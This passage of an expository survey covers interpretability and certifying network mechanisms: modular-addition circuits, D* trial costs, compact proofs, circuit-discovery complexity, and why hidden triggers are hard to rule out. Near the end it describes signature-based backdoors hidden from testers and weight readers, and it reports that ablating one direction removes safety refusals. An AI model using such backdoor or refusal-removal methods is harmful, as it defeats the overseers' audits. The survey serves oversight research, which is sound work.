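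The number of frequencies needs to grow only with log p. By the paper's formula, for p = 59, five random frequencies are enough to put the right answer ahead of every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score, with 90% probability. For p around a million, 13 are enough.

McCracken and colleagues accept that very different clock and pizza circuits could carry out this scheme. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock does not arise in practice. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and analysed each group, in hundreds of trained networks and in one of Zhong and colleagues' own clock models. In both the supposed clock networks and the supposed pizza networks, the neurons' values formed the pizza algorithm's disc of midpoints.

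Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how finely we describe the algorithm. The finer description matters to an overseer when it predicts errors. For example, a pizza network with only one circle would fail on opposite pairs, which the general scheme doesn't predict. *Position* (2026) cites several cases in which mechanisms varied between settings, so the networks handled edge cases differently.

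### When training forces the features

An assumption about a network's training can force it to use circles, though a limit on its size does not. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, prove the first claim for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. A network's margin is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong answer, with the total size of the weights held fixed. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the largest possible margin over all pairs of numbers, then every neuron responds to a single frequency, and every frequency has at least one neuron. For p = 71, the network needs at least 280 neurons, and there are 35 frequencies.

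Weights without this structure can also give the right answer for every pair, but with a smaller margin. Training favours a large margin because developers usually add a small penalty for large weights. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin of the best solution approaches the maximum. Gradient descent might not find the best solution, but the networks Morwani and colleagues trained came close to the predicted margin.

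This theorem can replace the lower bound in a certificate. An overseer could compute the margin from the scores on all 5,041 pairs and one number for the size of the weights, without looking at any neuron. However, the theorem covers only networks that reach the maximum exactly, so the overseer would need a version that tolerates small shortfalls. The conclusion also depends on the architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with a second hidden layer, or with trainable representations of the input numbers, use far fewer frequencies.

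Even when training forces a network to learn a certain type of feature, the random starting weights can determine which neuron learns which feature. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 neurons for p = 23. Each neuron learned one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. In a simplified model of training, the researchers prove that the frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the neuron's starting weights determine which one wins. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily find these features just because they can do the task, and tries to derive them from statistics of the training data. Its method also applies to other tasks, such as XOR, so researchers might be able to use it to predict some of a network's structure before training.

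### The price of a claim about mechanism

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines in general when an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism. The experiment has to distinguish the actual mechanism from every possible mechanism for which the claim is false. D* is the average information per trial that the best available experiment provides for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the hardest of these to rule out.

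If D* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. If D* is positive, certifying it with an error probability of at most α takes at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. He and colleagues give a test whose average number of trials approaches this bound as α shrinks.

Two small networks illustrate the case D* = 0. The first has four units that can each be 0 or 1. At every update, each unit computes whether an odd number of the other three are 1, with some chance of error. A tester sets unit 1 and reads it again two updates later. By then, the starting values of the other three units have each entered the calculation twice and cancelled out, so only the tester's input is left. The second network is a chain in which unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 then copies unit 2, also with errors. At the error rates used, the output matches the input about 58% of the time in both networks.

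Integrated information, which measures how far a system works as a whole and which one theory identifies with consciousness, is 0.28 bits for the first network and zero for the chain. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output after two updates can never certify that the first network's value is above zero. If the experimenter also records one interior unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1. Every recurrent network provably has a twin without loops that behaves identically at any one chosen delay. Each of the constructed equivalences disappears when the experimenter makes the right extra recording or intervention.

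### Same accuracy, different circuits

He et al. also compared trained networks by measuring their circuits. They ran a network on two inputs with different answers and copied the values of a few components from the first run into the second. They defined the circuit's size as the smallest number of components that had to be copied for the network to give the first input's answer more than 90% of the time.

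Researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence had an odd number of 1s. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They then examined ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed. Each model had to finish a sentence in which John gives something to Mary, and all ten were right 91–99% of the time. One attention head was enough to carry the answer in two models, while four models needed two heads and three needed three. In the last model, the smallest set they found had five heads.

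The formula for D* gives the cost of certifying that a particular set of heads works more than 90% of the time. If its true success rate is 95%, the hardest case to exclude is a rate of exactly 90%, so

D* = 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0167.

At α = 0.05, the claim requires at least 3.0/0.0167, or about 180, trials. If the true rate is 91%, it requires about 5,200. The number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the true rate's distance from the threshold, so a short test is unreliable when the two are close. When He and colleagues simply estimated success rates from 100 prompts, 38% of the time they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point.

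They tried their method on seven open models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing, they registered each claim, such as "at most three heads are enough", and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to test it. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time.

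They also certified a claim about safety training. When they removed a single direction from the internal values of five models, the models refused at most 1.4% of harmful requests, compared with 65–91% before. An overseer could not have learned from the original refusal rates that refusal depended on one direction.

An overseer needs access to a model's internal values to produce certificates of this kind. The certificates apply only to prompts like those in the test. Even on those prompts, a circuit that works 90% of the time may not explain the other 10%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that the circuit that researchers find for a single task can depend on how they word the prompts.

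### Proofs that read the weights

The certificates in earlier sections are conclusions about the mechanism drawn from behaviour. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do the reverse. They work out the mechanism from the weights and use it to prove how accurate the network is over all possible inputs.

They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In these networks, the attention head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows three of these strategies, with results averaged over the 151 networks.

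| Proof strategy | Computing operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Analyse the paths through the network separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues measured this understanding by how many dimensions of the network's behaviour the proof left unexplained. They also found some evidence that, of two proofs of similar length, the one based on an explanation closer to the real mechanism gives a better accuracy bound.

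The explanation is never complete. Small irregularities in the weights barely affect these networks' accuracy in practice, but if the explanation doesn't account for them, the proof must allow for their worst possible combination. These worst cases accumulate from one component to the next, which could make the bounds useless for large models. Even the 95.3% proof does not rule out errors on about 790,000 inputs.

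In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verification software to prove that a circuit agrees with the full network, to within a set tolerance, over a whole region of inputs. In their tests on image models, circuits found by the usual sampling methods could stop agreeing with the network after tiny changes to the input.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays stable when the dataset changes by a limited amount. It also repeated its circuit search on image data with 40 random seeds, and the resulting circuits overlapped by 97% on average. The search is therefore reproducible, but a different circuit could also be a correct explanation.

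An example from Hadad and colleagues shows why several explanations can be correct. A network has inputs x₁ and x₂, which are 0 or 1, and six components:

- The first computes x₂.
- The second and third each compute x₁.
- The fourth and fifth each compute whether x₁ and x₂ differ.
- The sixth is always 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components are 1, and this output always equals x₂. The first component alone reproduces the output. The second and fourth together also reproduce it, but neither is enough alone. A search that removes components until removing any more would change the output might therefore stop at the pair and miss the single component.

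### How hard it is to find an explanation

Finding the smallest explanation can also take too much computation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies which input features are enough to determine a network's decision on a given input. For ordinary feed-forward networks, checking whether a proposed set of features is enough is coNP-complete. One counterexample can rule out a set, but nobody knows a general way to confirm a correct set with a short proof. Finding the smallest set is harder still under the usual conjectures. For decision trees, however, an efficient algorithm can check a proposed set.

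Those results concern input features, whereas Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study the search for circuits inside a network. They define an easier target, the quasi-minimal circuit, which only has to contain at least one component it cannot work without. A binary search finds one with a number of checks proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, although each check may take a lot of computation. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had earlier reported that a task facing researchers who study cognition through its implementation is hard even under ideal conditions, and that no efficient method can approximate the answer.

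Hardness results of this kind usually assume that P ≠ NP or a similar conjecture. They also concern the worst case, so a search may still succeed on a particular trained network, as it did in the audits by He and colleagues.

### Why absence is hard to certify

An overseer often wants to confirm that something is absent from a network, such as a hidden trigger. One example can prove that a network uses a piece of information, but proving that it never does requires an argument about every possible input. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proves that for a system given as a circuit, checking whether one input variable could be removed without changing any decision is coNP-complete.

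Simas illustrates the difference with a program that classifies handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all its decisions on 510 test images, but 15 were needed to reproduce them on all 4.3 billion possible combinations of block values. Four blocks therefore seemed unnecessary in testing but could change a decision on other inputs. Simas could check every combination because the program was a decision tree, which divides the inputs into a manageable number of groups.

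Lower bounds seldom help to prove that a network is not doing something else as well, because they give only the minimum that a task requires. To exclude a second activity, an overseer would have to show that the network has too little capacity for both. A recurrent network that must recall any of 10,000 bits can store them all in 10,000 bits of memory. If its state has 160,000 bits, 150,000 are free. Watching for one particular string of 64 bits takes only 65 states, or seven bits of memory. Even in a network with almost no spare capacity, two activities might share some of the work and so need less than the sum of their separate requirements. The clearest exception is an automaton with the fewest states its task allows, such as the three-state one for division by three, which has no room for a trigger.

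The formula for D* shows how many trials it can take to establish, by testing outputs, that a network lacks a behaviour. Suppose we claim that none of N possible inputs triggers a hidden response. The hardest case to exclude is a network that gives that response to just one input. Since the tester doesn't know which one, the best plan is to spread the trials evenly, so only one trial in N is informative. D* is then proportional to 1/N, and the number of trials needed is proportional to N. For the lists of twenty ten-digit numbers in the addition example, N is 10^200.

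Access to a network's internals reduces the work needed for certification when there are few possibilities to exclude. He et al. needed about 1,000 interventions to certify that no single attention head in a model was enough to carry an answer. They needed 100,000 to 300,000 to exclude every pair of heads.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even complete access to the weights may not be enough to identify the mechanism. As an example of mechanisms that audits can miss, He and colleagues mention *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors. Roughly, it proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a response to secret inputs that no efficient test can find.

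One way to plant a backdoor is to have the model check whether its input contains a valid digital signature and change its answer if it does. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input, so a tester who queries the model has practically no chance of finding one. The signature check might be visible in the weights, but for some simple kinds of model, the paper also shows how to hide a backdoor from someone who reads every weight.

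These backdoors require a deliberate attacker, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. That is reassuring only if the overseer trusts the developer. An overseer who doesn't could ask to verify the training process, including its random choices, since even a backdoor that nobody can find has to get into the model somehow.

Another reply is that users may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Random self-reduction, the method described earlier for tracking permutations, does this by giving the network only random moves, so an attacker can no longer deliver the secret trigger. It works only for tasks with a suitable randomization, and nobody knows one for most of what people ask language models to do.
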